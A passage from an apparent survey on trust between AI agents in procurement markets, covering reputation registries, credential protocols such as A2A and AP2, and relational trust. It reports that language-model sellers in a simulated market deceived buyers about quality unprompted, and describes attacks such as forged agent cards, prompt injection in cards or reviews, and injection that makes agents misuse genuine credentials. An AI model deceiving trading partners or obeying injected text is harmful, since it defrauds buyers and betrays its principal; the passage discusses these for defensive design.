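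If a fraction α of players leaves each round, the average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α). The loss is about 5% when players stay for ten rounds on average and about 14% when they stay for four. For an honest new supplier, dues might be lower prices, small first orders or payment only after inspection. An operator that starts a fresh agent for every job would face these dues on every job unless the agents could share a name.

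Charging for each new name would make the dues explicit, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat would keep out honest participants with little money. Friedman and Resnick preferred a system in which an intermediary offers each person one permanent pseudonym per marketplace and keeps their real identity secret. Anyone who used an ordinary, replaceable name instead would be showing that they wanted to be able to abandon it. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue one pseudonym per principal rather than per agent, since an operator can create as many agents as it likes.

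Even an agent with a lot to lose may decide to exploit its reputation. Gatta and colleagues model an agent whose reputation brings it more business, which also increases how much it can steal at once. If the agent can easily get a new name and quickly rebuild a credible record, reputation alone may not keep it honest.

### Ratings on a live registry

AI agents already have an open reputation system. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for listing agents, ratings and independent checks of their work on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. The identity and rating registries opened on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, and anyone can register an agent.

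Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
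| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal of flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers by tracing who first funded their accounts and grouping those with a common source. A common source suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, since one company may fund accounts for many unrelated users. But the largest groups also went through long lists of agents, giving the same scores with the same labels, which looks automated.

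The registry's own summary of an agent's ratings is a plain average, and reviewers can enter almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this, but one top rating would still lift the median agent above 90. At the median price on Base, the 34 false ratings in the earlier example would cost about nine cents. There is little to steal so far, since the median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments. Xiong and colleagues did not try to establish whether manipulated scores had caused anyone a loss.

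The deployed registry only stops an agent's owner or operator from rating it, and an owner can evade this by opening another account. An earlier draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* required the rated agent to authorize each reviewer in advance. That would have blocked complaints from strangers, but a dishonest seller could have authorized its own false accounts and refused to authorize its victims. The draft noted that Sybil attacks would remain possible and left others to build services that assess reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist. They recommend using a median instead of an average, asking for evidence of a real transaction, and limiting the influence of each principal rather than each account.

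### Experiments with language-model traders

Sellers may find it worthwhile to cheat even when ratings are genuine. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, built a simulated market in which OpenAI's GPT-4o played all the buyers and sellers. Each seller privately chose whether to make high- or low-quality goods and which quality to advertise. The price depended on the advertised quality, so a seller could profit by passing off low-quality goods as high-quality ones. Buyers learned the true quality after paying and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which other buyers could see only after a delay.

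When ratings were the only safeguard, the sellers exploited weaknesses in the rating system without anyone telling them to. In a second version, sellers could back a claim with a stake, which they lost if a buyer showed the claim was false. Deception fell, and the market did better and was more stable, even when the researchers put sellers under financial pressure. The result comes from a single, now old model, but human sellers behave similarly. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay that found negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left the site.

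Other researchers let agents gossip instead of giving scores. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) describes RepuNet, in which each agent considers after every encounter whether it was satisfied, then decides whether to talk about the encounter and to whom. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) objects that RepuNet depends on altruistic agents that its designers place in the group, and studies gossip among purely self-interested agents.

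Gossip can include details that a numerical score leaves out. The buying agent might learn that a supplier's eight good deliveries were castings and its two bad ones were electronics. But a written review could also contain a prompt injection.

### What the record is a record of

All these methods assume that whoever earned the record will also fill the next order. On ERC-8004, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the owner can edit the description attached to it. A fraudster could therefore buy an identity with 18 good deliveries. Early in the online discussion of *ERC-8004*, a developer objected that a rated agent may perform differently after it is sold. Yet a change of owner is weak evidence of fraud. Xiong and colleagues found that one platform's account had transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 agent identities to other addresses, apparently because the platform registers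 agents for its users.

An operator can also keep an agent's name but replace its model, instructions or tools. If the operator announces the change, the buying agent could carry over part of the old record, but nothing in the record shows what fraction is right. Suppose the supplier had 18 good deliveries before the change. With half weight on those deliveries, its score is 0.91 and the buying agent accepts, but with a tenth, the score is 0.74 and the buying agent declines.

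One option is to attach the reputation to the model. Evidence then builds up quickly because every copy contributes to it, and a new account name doesn't erase the record. But an honest supplier and a swindler can use the same model with different instructions, so the model's average conduct is weak evidence of what this supplier has told it to do.

The deployment, meaning a particular model with particular instructions and tools, is closer to what produced the past results. Its record is usually short, however, because operators often change these parts. Resetting the record after each change would also penalize operators for honestly reporting a bug fix, since they could keep their score by hiding it.

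An agent's principal stays the same through upgrades and loses future business if the agent behaves badly. But a firm with twenty years of honest trading can still launch an incompetent agent, and a new firm has no record. The buyer also needs to know which principal is behind a name, which usually means relying on an outside issuer.

It makes sense to use the principal's record to judge whether the supplier intends to deliver, and the deployment's record to judge whether it can. If the estimated probability is 0.95 that the supplier intends to deliver and 0.9 that it succeeds when it tries, p is about 0.86. But a bad delivery rarely shows whether the principal or the deployment was at fault.

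None of these records shows how an agent behaves when someone redirects it in the middle of a task. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, point out that an attacker can manipulate even a well-rated agent into behaving in ways its record would not suggest. If its 18 good deliveries were all ordinary orders, its 0.95 doesn't predict how it will handle a message written to mislead it. Attackers also have the most to gain from manipulating well-rated agents, because buyers entrust the most to them. Hu and Rong would use reputation only as a supplement and require proof or a stake before any high-impact action. Ratings can't replace these safeguards, because the attacker may have used the agent on every open order before the first bad rating appears.

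## Institution-based trust in credentials, rules and enforcement

If a supplier's incentives and ratings don't give the buying agent enough confidence, the agent can turn to parties outside the deal, such as a certifier that has inspected the supplier, a bank that holds the payment, or a court that can order a refund. The sociologist Lynne Zucker gave an influential account of how a whole economy came to depend on such arrangements.

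### Zucker's three sources of trust

Zucker (1986) treated trust as a set of expectations that everyone involved in an exchange shares. According to *Understanding Trust from the Perspective of Sociological Neoinstitutionalism* (Möllering, 2005), she identified three ways people come to share these expectations. Process-based trust grows out of past dealings that the trustor took part in or knows of by reputation. Characteristic-based trust comes from social similarity, such as a common family background or ethnicity, which leads people to expect that they see things alike. Institution-based trust comes from formal structures such as professions, banks and legal regulation, so it can extend to people who share neither a history nor a background.

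Zucker argued that Americans relied more and more on formal institutions between 1840 and 1920. Shapiro (1987), in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, lists the changes Zucker held responsible for the decline of personal trust. Immigration and internal migration mixed people from different cultures, trade spread over greater distances and across social groups, and companies grew, failed and replaced one another quickly. Merchants could no longer count on knowing their customers, or on knowing someone who did.

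An open market of AI agents has the same features, and its participants turn over faster. Similarity is also a poor guide to trustworthiness there, since an honest supplier and a swindler can use the same model.

Möllering stresses that Zucker saw institutions mainly as systems of rules and meanings through which people know what to expect, rather than as guarantors that punish cheats. Bachmann and Inkpen (2007), in *Trust and Institutions*, stay closer to the idea of a guarantor, though they mean impersonal structures rather than a person. Agents need both guarantors and shared meanings. When a supplier's agent marks an order "completed", the buying agent has to know whether that means shipped or accepted. A shared definition does not make either agent honest, but without one they cannot agree on whether the supplier kept its promise.

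### How an institution lets strangers deal

Shapiro studied people, such as bank depositors and hospital patients, who have to rely on strangers they can neither instruct nor watch. She called the rules, organizations and specialists that protect these people "guardians". Guardians limit what a trustee may do, for example by separating jobs so that a thief would need an accomplice. They also vouch for trustees, as auditors, licensing boards and the inspectors of kosher butchers do. Finally, they compensate people who are harmed. For example, when a court appoints someone to manage the money of a person who cannot, the appointee buys a bond equal to the value of the estate.

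Vouching gives the buying agent a reason to raise p in Coleman's rule, while limits and compensation reduce L. Suppose the manufacturer could lose 80, of which 50 is the price of the parts and 30 is lost production. If a guarantor refunds the price of bad parts, L falls to 30 and the buying agent needs a p of 0.6 instead of 0.8.

Contract law often helps create trust without anyone invoking it. Bachmann and Inkpen explain that it works best when both sides are only vaguely aware of the penalties behind it, because it aligns their expectations long before any conflict. Once one side sues, the law has largely failed in this role, since a lawsuit takes time and money and may end the relationship. But a contract does little to create trust if both sides know that no court will enforce it.

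### Who guards the guardians

The buying agent also has to trust the guarantor to pay the refund. If the guarantor honors only three claims in four, the agent's average loss on bad parts rises from 30 to 42.5, and the threshold rises to 0.68. Shapiro's central point is that guardians are trustees too. They know more than the people they protect, work out of sight, and have their own reasons to cheat.

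Many auditors and others who vouch for firms depend on the firms they judge. Shapiro notes that a single client could provide half or more of an accounting firm's revenue, so an honest but damaging report could be "corporate suicide". Some swindlers seek out inspection because a passing grade attracts customers, and they hope to get an incompetent or corrupt inspector. Shapiro also describes stock frauds in which the insurer that supposedly protected investors' money was a shell with no assets, often run by the swindlers themselves.

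Adding another guardian to watch over the existing ones only moves the problem to the new guardian, and Shapiro foresaw a spiral in which people respond to each failure of trust by placing more trust. Tighter rules also leave a trustee less room to use the judgment it was hired for. For example, a buying agent that may order only one exact part number can't accept a better part at a lower price.

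Möllering replies that the spiral starts only if people respond to every doubt by adding another control, instead of deciding at some point that the system works well enough. A buying agent can calculate when to stop adding controls. Suppose one order in ten goes wrong, and a watchdog would raise the share of refund claims that the guarantor honors from 75% to 85%. The watchdog would save the manufacturer an average of 0.5 per order, so it's worth having only if it costs less than that per order.

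Williamson would have seen this as support for his view. In the article that discussed the shipowner's loan, he argued that institutional trust is an indirect form of calculation. Traders take laws, professions and regulators into account when they organize a deal, and strong institutions make some deals worthwhile that would otherwise need costly private safeguards.

Williamson is right about an agent that works through the refund example. But his argument leaves out Zucker's view that institutions first settle what counts as a delivery or a breach. No one can estimate the probability of either until that is settled. Parties also often rely on institutions without making an estimate themselves. If the buying agent is told to accept any supplier on an approved list, it calculates nothing, and its safety depends on how carefully someone else drew up the list.

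### Three protocols for agents

Several open protocols and the ERC-8004 registries now supply parts of an institutional framework for agents. Agent2Agent (A2A) standardizes how agents describe themselves, find one another and delegate tasks. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets an agent pay on someone's behalf.

Hu and Rong compare these protocols by the grounds each offers for relying on an agent. Besides stake and reputation, they list four others. A "claim" is an agent's own description of itself. A "brief" is a signed credential, usually from a third party. "Proof" is cryptographic evidence about what an agent did or is running, and "constraint" means technical limits on what it can do.

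| | A2A | AP2 | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent's published card | Entry on a list of approved participants | A card linked to a registered identity |
| Brief | Website certificates and access tokens | Signed authorizations and verified identities | Outside credentials, if the agent adds them |
| Proof | None | Signatures on each authorization | Checks by third parties on the agent's work |
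| Stake | None | None | Money that can back those checks |
| Reputation | None | None | Shared ratings |
| Constraint | The access controls of each company | Agents do not handle payment details themselves | Program code, for deals that run through it |

Users can add what a protocol lacks. For example, a firm could use A2A for messages and AP2 for payments, and buy insurance separately. Hu and Rong consider A2A well suited to companies that already know each other but weak among strangers, because an agent's card contains only what the agent claims about itself.

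A2A reached its first stable version in March 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organizations back the protocol, and Huawei uses it to connect its phones' built-in assistant with agents inside apps. The foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, took over the project in August.

AP2 is less mature. In April 2026, Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes authentication standards. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that the alliance set up two technical groups, one on how agents authenticate and one on payments. At the end of July, a tracker run by the software vendor Lumar (2026) listed early pilots but no verified production use by a third party.

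### Names and identity

A buying agent first has to find the supplier's agent and establish whose it is. With A2A, it fetches a card from a standard address on the supplier's website. The card lists the agent's skills, where to send work and how to log in. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), describes two attacks on the card. An attacker can copy a trusted card and change only the address for sending work, so that orders go to the attacker. An attacker can also hide a prompt injection in the card's descriptions, which the buying agent's model will read.

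Version 1.0 specifies how to sign a card so that changes show:

1. The supplier arranges the card's contents in a standard form, so that the same contents always produce exactly the same text.
2. It signs the text with a private key that only it should hold.
3. The buying agent rebuilds the text from the card it received and checks the signature against the supplier's public key. If anyone has changed a single character of the address, the check fails.

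The Agentic AI Foundation describes signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification", but Ghumare, writing on the foundation's own site, points out that a signature protects the card's integrity without establishing identity. A swindler can write a card, sign it with his own key and pass the check. The buying agent still has to find out who owns the key and decide whether to do business with them, and A2A has no standard registry it could consult. A signed card may also be unsafe to read, since the signer may have written a prompt injection into it.

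The Agent Name Service (ANS), now a Linux Foundation project, aims to fill this gap by building on the domain name system used for websites. Sine (2026) makes the case for it in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*. He is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and contributed to the standard. He says businesses could use ANS to check who operates an agent, whether its software matches the registered version, and whether its owner or software has changed.

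Sine gives the example of a supplier that secretly buys the procurement agent its customers use and nudges it to recommend the supplier's products. The agent's name and software stay the same. ANS could expose the sale, but only if someone reports the new owner to the registry, and the supplier has a strong incentive not to report it. A software check might also miss the nudge if the supplier made it by adding a line to the agent's instructions.

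ERC-8004 gives each agent a lasting identifier that agents on any platform can look up. But because anyone can register, an entry shows only which account controls the identifier.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is still working out what an agent's identity should refer to. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports on the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. The working groups on delegated access and on the identity of running software held a joint session that touched on the difference between a program and one running copy of it. An exploratory session discussed delegation between agents and how to trace it. If a buying agent starts a subagent to collect quotes, a supplier might need to know which program the subagent runs, which copy it is, or only that the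 manufacturer takes responsibility for it.

### Authority to act and to pay

Flanagan stresses that knowing which software is making a request reveals very little about whether to allow it. The supplier needs evidence that the manufacturer authorized this purchase. If the buying agent has passed the job to a subagent, there should be two signed grants, one from the manufacturer to the buying agent and one from the buying agent to the subagent. The supplier checks both signatures and confirms that the second grant is no wider than the first. A grant allowing the subagent to spend 500 is invalid if the buying agent could spend only 100.

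A2A lets an agent pause a task when it lacks a permission it needs. Its request for that permission can travel back up the chain to whoever can grant it. Ghumare explains that the pause itself does not authorize anything, and that agents must not assume a permission obtained during one pause covers later messages in the same task. He also advises sending login credentials through a separate channel, because otherwise every agent in the chain could read them.

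AP2 applies the same idea to payments. Its central document is the mandate, a signed credential that records what the buyer has authorized. According to Hu and Rong, it can include a spending cap, a summary of the cart and whether a human was present. The manufacturer might sign a mandate for 1,000 steel brackets of a given grade, for no more than 60 in total, before Friday. The buying agent presents the mandate with the payment, and the seller can check that the purchase is within its terms.

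Version 0.2, which Google released with the donation, supports payments when no human is present. The FIDO Alliance describes these as purchases an agent makes on its own from instructions its user approved in advance. The user doesn't see the final cart, so the instructions have to be precise enough to rule out a bad purchase. Hu and Rong point out that a mandate proves authorization but not that the agent reasoned well. If the mandate doesn't mention size and the buying agent hallucinates that brackets of the wrong size will fit, the mandate's signature is still valid.

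A mandate can also reveal too much. A supplier that sees a cap of 60 has little reason to accept 50, so the buying agent should show the cap to the payment provider and not to the seller. In a more personal example from Flanagan, a traveler's agent looks for a flight that suits her medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer knowing. No party needs all of this information. A seller could check that the agent has authority without learning who granted it, but someone may still be able to piece the details together if the agent presents the same identifier everywhere.

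### Logs, disputes and liability

If the deal goes wrong, the manufacturer has to show what the supplier promised. Both agents should therefore sign each offer and acceptance, number the messages and keep their own copies. The signatures make it hard for either side to deny sending a message, and the numbers reveal if one is missing. Hu and Rong warn that without such precautions, an agent might log only the actions that look good. Even a complete record of the messages may not explain why the supplier's agent promised something it couldn't deliver. Ghumare notes that one request can pass through several systems, each monitored separately.

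Somebody must then decide the dispute. A2A leaves this to the parties. AP2's signed records can support a claim, and Hu and Rong expect ordinary payment practices such as chargebacks, in which a card issuer reverses a payment, to handle much of the dispute resolution. ERC-8004 can coordinate third parties who repeat a computation and may lose a stake if they report falsely. This works for digital tasks that another computer can rerun, but no program can repeat the casting of a steel bracket, so a dispute over the metal needs a laboratory that both sides trust.

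An award is useful only if someone pays it. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. She asks who is responsible if an agent exceeds its budget, buys something its user had forbidden, or discloses a secret while doing a legitimate job.

A starting point is the law on human agents, under which a principal is generally bound by what it authorized and by what it led the other side to reasonably believe it had authorized. A signed mandate makes both easier to judge. If the buying agent orders 500 worth of brackets on a mandate for 60, a supplier that saw the mandate can hardly argue that it was misled. But a manufacturer that signed a vague mandate will probably have to pay for a foolish purchase that fits it.

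In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case concerned wrong information on the airline's own website, so it leaves open harder questions, such as who pays when a stranger's prompt injection makes an agent sign a contract.

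Liability also protects a buyer only if the principal has assets. A credential may correctly identify the supplier as a company registered last week with 10 in the bank. A judgment for 80 against that company is worth at most 10. Hu and Rong would accept pseudonyms for low-risk actions, but for high-risk ones they would tie agents to a legal entity, or at least to a pseudonym that allows legal recourse. A careful buyer would also ask what the legal entity owns or who insures it.

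### How credentials fail

A credential is more informative when its issuer screens more strictly. Suppose 60% of the suppliers in a market would send good parts. A careful certifier approves 95% of these and 10% of the rest, so a certificate raises the buying agent's estimate that a supplier will send good parts from 0.6 to 0.93. If a careless certifier approves the same share of good suppliers but 60% of the bad ones, its certificate raises the estimate to only 0.70. A certifier that the suppliers have captured approves everyone, so its certificate leaves the estimate at 0.6.

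Hu and Rong recommend having several issuers so that no single one becomes too powerful. But a bad supplier can then apply to all of them and show only the certificate it gets. If five independent certifiers each approve 10% of bad suppliers, a given bad supplier has a 41% chance of being approved by at least one. A certificate from any of the five raises the estimate to 0.79, just short of the 0.8 that the buying agent needs when no refund is available. The buying agent can avoid this problem by choosing one certifier in advance. Shapiro also observed that certifiers may soften their standards when they compete for the business of the firms they inspect.

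A credential can also remain valid after the facts it certifies have changed. If an issuer takes a day to withdraw one, an agent that closes a deal every minute can use it 1,440 more times. The issuer could make credentials expire after ten minutes and renew them automatically, which would limit the damage to about ten deals once it stopped renewing. But then every honest agent would have to stop work when the issuer's computers went down. Short lifetimes also don't help until the issuer notices that something is wrong, because it keeps renewing the credential until then.

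A thief who steals the supplier's private key can sign offers that pass every check, because a signature shows which key someone used but not who used it. With AI agents, an attacker may not need to steal the key. Hu and Rong note that no prompt can produce a valid credential from a third party, which is a strength. But a prompt injection can persuade an agent to use the credentials it already has, and the resulting signature is genuine.

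A buyer can also read too much into a genuine credential. A supplier certified for castings may offer electronics, and its agent may present the certificate as if it covered both. A program can catch this only if the certificate and the order use the same categories. Ghumare points out that A2A describes skills by names, tags and examples, with no common definitions, so a language model often has to judge whether "precision parts" includes brake fittings. A persuasive seller can influence that judgment.

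Some rules have nobody to enforce them, and a supplier that knows this has little reason to comply. Developers can use A2A's tools to test whether an agent's messages conform to the A2A specification, but those tests don't show whether the agent delivers what it promises. ERC-8004's independent checks protect a buyer only if the buyer insists on them.

When one organization enforces the rules, everyone depends on it. AP2 began with lists of approved participants, which Hu and Rong think may concentrate power in platforms. If a platform removes an honest supplier by mistake, the supplier loses its customers overnight. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presents the donation as a way to keep AP2 independent of any platform. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, adds that it helps keep Google deeply embedded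 in the field. Both can be true, because shared governance limits one company's control over the text of a standard but doesn't stop most agents from depending on the same few firms to issue credentials and process payments.

### Identity and intention

*Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) raises a common objection to all this work. It grants that the identity systems now being built will show who is at the door, but argues that this "won't tell you whether to open the door." An agent can prove its name, owner and authority while planning to cheat.

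Knowing a supplier's identity can affect its intentions, even though it doesn't reveal them. The buyer can sue the supplier, report it and refuse to deal with it again, which gives a lasting company with something to lose a reason not to cheat. Identity doesn't deter a disposable company and, like a stake, it doesn't deter an outsider who takes over the supplier's agent.

The payments industry also uses the word "intent", but more narrowly. An AP2 mandate records what the buyer wants to purchase, and Mastercard has contributed a framework called Verifiable Intent to the same standards effort. These tools protect the buyer from its own agent and the seller from false claims that nobody authorized the purchase, but they provide no evidence about what the seller plans to ship.

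### A deal in which every credential is valid

Suppose the buying agent orders the 1,000 brackets for 50. It fetches the supplier's card, checks the signature and confirms through a name service that the key belongs to a real manufacturer whose agent hasn't changed hands. The careful certifier approved the supplier's factory in March and hasn't withdrawn its approval. The supplier's agent has authority to sell, the purchase fits the buyer's mandate, and both agents sign the order. The brackets arrive on time but crack within a week because the supplier switched to a cheaper alloy in June.

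All the credentials in this deal were true, but none was evidence about the metal in this batch. The certificate described the factory as it was in March, and the other documents showed who was dealing, on whose authority and on what terms.

The institutions still reduce the damage. The signed order names the grade of steel, and a laboratory charges 5 to show that the brackets don't match it. If claims like this succeed three times in four, the manufacturer loses 47.5 on average instead of 80, and the threshold for accepting is about 0.70. The buying agent's estimate was 0.93, so it was right to place the order, even though the order turned out badly.

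The buying agent could have paid the laboratory to test the batch before releasing the money. If the test catches every bad batch and the manufacturer can then buy elsewhere in time, testing is worthwhile when p is below about 0.89. At 0.93, testing costs more than it saves, so an agent that looks only at the average would skip it for certified suppliers. A certified supplier that works this out can change the alloy with little risk of discovery, so the buying agent has reason to test some certified batches at random.

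## Relational trust built on commitment and shared history

Suppose the supplier of the cracked brackets admits that it changed the alloy and replaces the whole batch at its own expense, before the manufacturer has made a claim. The buying agent now knows something about this supplier that it could not have learned from a certificate. Relational trust grows out of such episodes. Lewicki and colleagues report that Rousseau and her coauthors describe it as trust that comes from repeated dealings, is based on evidence from within the relationship, and eventually involves emotion.

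The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in 1985 that social relations are "mainly responsible for the production of trust in economic life", in a passage quoted by Williamson. He thought economists relied too heavily on institutions designed to penalize cheating, which substitute for trust without producing it and encourage people to look for ways around them. He also thought that a general morality explained little beyond cases like the traveler who leaves a tip in a restaurant he will never visit again. He used the term "embeddedness" to describe how people trade within networks of continuing personal ties, which affect how they behave.

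Granovetter argued that people rely on a general reputation only when they have nothing better. A report from a trusted acquaintance who has dealt with the other party is more valuable, and one's own experience is the most valuable. It is detailed and easy to get, and the trustor knows that it is accurate. The other party also has a financial reason to protect a continuing relationship, and the social ties that often develop within it discourage cheating. Granovetter contrasted a crowd stampeding out of a burning theater with a family in a burning house. Each stranger in the theater has reason to run because the others might, while the family members are confident that they can count on one another.

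Software could have some of these advantages. After fifty orders, the buying agent could hold a complete record of what the supplier promised and delivered. But it can't be sure that record is accurate if someone else can edit its memory. It is also unclear what the social side of a relationship between two programs would be.

### From calculation to identification

Roy Lewicki and Barbara Bunker described trust as growing in three stages. In the first, calculus-based trust, each side compares what it gains by continuing the relationship with what it would gain by cheating or leaving. Many relationships stop there because neither side needs more. A dry cleaner's customer, for example, only wants clean clothes at a fair price.

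Knowledge-based trust develops when the parties have seen each other in enough situations to predict each other's behavior. Lewicki and Bunker thought that even a bad habit could help build this trust. If a friend who says seven o'clock always arrives at seven thirty, others can plan around it. The example fits poorly with Mayer and colleagues' distinction between trust and predictability, since the habit makes the friend easier to plan for but no more trustworthy.

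A few relationships reach identification-based trust, in which each side understands and shares the other's wishes so well that either could act for the other. Lewicki and colleagues cite research on close relationships in which partners gradually shift from maximizing their own results to caring about the joint result. Each partner trusts the other more after seeing them give something up.

The evidence for the first stage is shaky. An early questionnaire study found all three kinds of trust, but in later studies the answers to the questions about calculation did not group together as a separate kind. In the model by Rousseau and her coauthors, calculative and relational trust exist side by side rather than in fixed stages, and the relational share grows as the relationship continues.

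An agent could plausibly acquire the knowledge in the second stage. For example, the buying agent might learn that the supplier is late every August but always gives warning. Identification raises a difficulty for agents that friends do not have, because each agent acts for a principal. A supplier's agent that tried to maximize the joint result might give the manufacturer a discount that its own firm had not approved.

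### Personal trust in Williamson and Cohen

According to Cohen, Williamson thought personal trust has three marks. The trustor does not monitor the other person. The trustor is also forgiving when something goes wrong, as when someone assumes a friend's insult was a joke. Finally, the trustor treats the relationship as a whole, on "all-or-none terms", instead of deciding about each exchange separately.

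Because of these marks, Williamson confined personal trust to family, friends and lovers. Business depends on calculation, and a firm could hardly calculate if it gave up monitoring, excused bad deliveries and refused to judge each deal separately. He also thought that calculation spoils close relationships. He cited the philosopher Robert Nozick, for whom a couple aims to form a "we", so a spouse still willing to "trade up" has already devalued the marriage. Allan Silver's *Friendship and trust as moral ideals* describes a similar ideal of friendship, in which friends who carefully monitor what each gets from the other diminish the friendship, because the monitoring implies that they value it for its benefits.

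Cohen replies by separating what trust is from why someone trusts. On his account, to trust a supplier to deliver on Friday is to rely on its commitment to do so. The commitment may be a promise or may come with a role, as a taxi driver's does. It creates a moral obligation, so a supplier that breaks it without good reason wrongs the buyer. The buyer may still calculate when deciding whether to accept the commitment. It might study suppliers' records, allow extra days in its schedule and choose the supplier it expects to be most profitable. If it then relies on that supplier's commitment and gives up monitoring and penalties, it trusts in a sense that meets Williamson's own requirements.

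Cohen doubts that the other two marks, forgiveness and all-or-none terms, belong to trust. A parent may trust a neighbor to collect the children from school and stop trusting her the first time she forgets. Someone may trust his brother with everything except the car. Both marks seem to be features of friendship and marriage, which often involve trust. This makes Cohen's account easier to apply to agents, since a buying agent could rely on one promise from a supplier without treating the supplier as a friend.

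Cohen's account, however, has two demanding conditions. First, the trustor must expect the commitment itself to be at least a possible reason for the trustee to act. Katherine Hawley's account requires only that the trustee have a commitment and fulfill it. Second, the trustor must be relying on that commitment, and an observer cannot see whether this is so. Two firms that deal without a contract look the same whether the buyer relies on the supplier's word or on its desire for profit. Cohen suggests interviewing the parties, but that works only if their answers reflect their actual reasons.

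Giving up monitoring completely would also be reckless for an agent that can lose 80 on a bad order. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) offers a more practical view, in which trust determines how often an agent checks that another is keeping its promises. Trust saves the effort of checking, but an agent stops checking altogether only when its trust is complete.

### Promises kept for the sake of future business

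What economists call a "relational contract" looks similar. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) defines relational contracts as informal agreements sustained by the value of the future relationship. They are common within and between firms. Neither side needs a court because breaking the agreement would cost more in lost business than it would save. This is the repeated-dealing condition from the discussion of calculative trust.

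Suppose replacing the cracked brackets costs the supplier 60, and the supplier expects future profits of 100 from the manufacturer. A supplier that cares only about those profits will replace the brackets, and so will one that feels bound by its word, so the buying agent learns little about which kind it has. If the replacement costs 150, only the supplier that feels bound will pay for it.

Baker and colleagues show that merging two firms changes how strongly each side is tempted to break an informal agreement. A takeover can therefore end a relational contract even if no one's character has changed. For most orders, it hardly matters whether a supplier is reliable because of its character or because it values the relationship, since the buying agent gets good parts either way. The difference matters when one order becomes unusually valuable or the supplier's plans change.

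### What an agent would need

Suppose the supplier's agent promises in June to keep a furnace free for the manufacturer in September, with no penalty if it doesn't. For the manufacturer's agent to rely on that promise, the supplier's agent must still exist in September, remember the promise, and keep the furnace free because of the promise, even if another customer offers twice the price.

People usually meet the first two conditions without trying. The table shows how all four apply to three things an operator can easily do to the supplier's agent.

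| | Restored in August from a backup made in May | Given a new model in July | Split into two copies in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing identity | The same model and instructions, with three months missing | The same name and account, but something else makes the decisions | Two agents with equal claims to be the one that promised |
| Memory | The promise is gone | The promise survives in notes that another model made | Both remember making the promise |
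| Being bound | Only if the firm kept its own record | Only if the firm, or the new model, accepts the old promise | Unclear which copy has to perform |
| Conduct under temptation | Earlier conduct is still good evidence | Earlier conduct is weak evidence | Earlier conduct is evidence about both, until they diverge |

Restoring the buying agent from a backup does just as much damage. In Chen's checking game, Claude Opus 4.6, paired with a teammate that was always right, made about 1.3 checks per game when it remembered earlier games and about 4.9 when it did not. Four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85% when they could remember. A buying agent restored to a date before it knew the supplier would presumably go back to treating it as a stranger. If the backup came from the good months before a fraud, the agent would trust the supplier as much as it did then.

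When a firm replaces its model, the new one can read the old one's notes and learn what the firm promised. But the notes don't give it the disposition that led the old model to keep promises, so the old model's record is weaker evidence of how the new one will behave. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven recent models could pay to test either of two partners, one of which might later be replaced. In 32 scenarios neither test was worth its price, but the models still bought 108 tests, and 107 of them were of the partner that would stay. This suggests that the models took into account that evidence about a partner may not apply to its replacement. However, the scenarios stated the rules, while in a market the supplier might not announce a replacement.

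Copying is the strangest case because neither copy is an impostor. If both remember promising to keep the furnace free, each may leave that to the other, or each may sell it to a different customer. The copies also lack the irreplaceability that Silver thought friends value in each other. If either copy would serve the buying agent equally well, that agent is relying on the model or on the firm behind it. Copies can also share errors or collude, so a reference from one about the other is weak evidence.

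Whether an agent can be bound is a problem in all three cases, and even when nothing has happened to the agent. The supplier's agent can't bind itself against its own principal, which could tell it in August to give the furnace to someone else. An engineer could fix this by locking the reservation in a booking system that neither the agent nor its operator can change, but then the buying agent would be relying on the lock. On Cohen's account, commitment has no role where a device compels performance, so the more effective the lock, the less the arrangement involves relational trust.

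### What models say about trust and what they do

In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tried to create relational trust between pairs of agents running on the same model, then compared what the trusting agent said with what it did. They ran the experiments in July 2025 with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which are all old models now.

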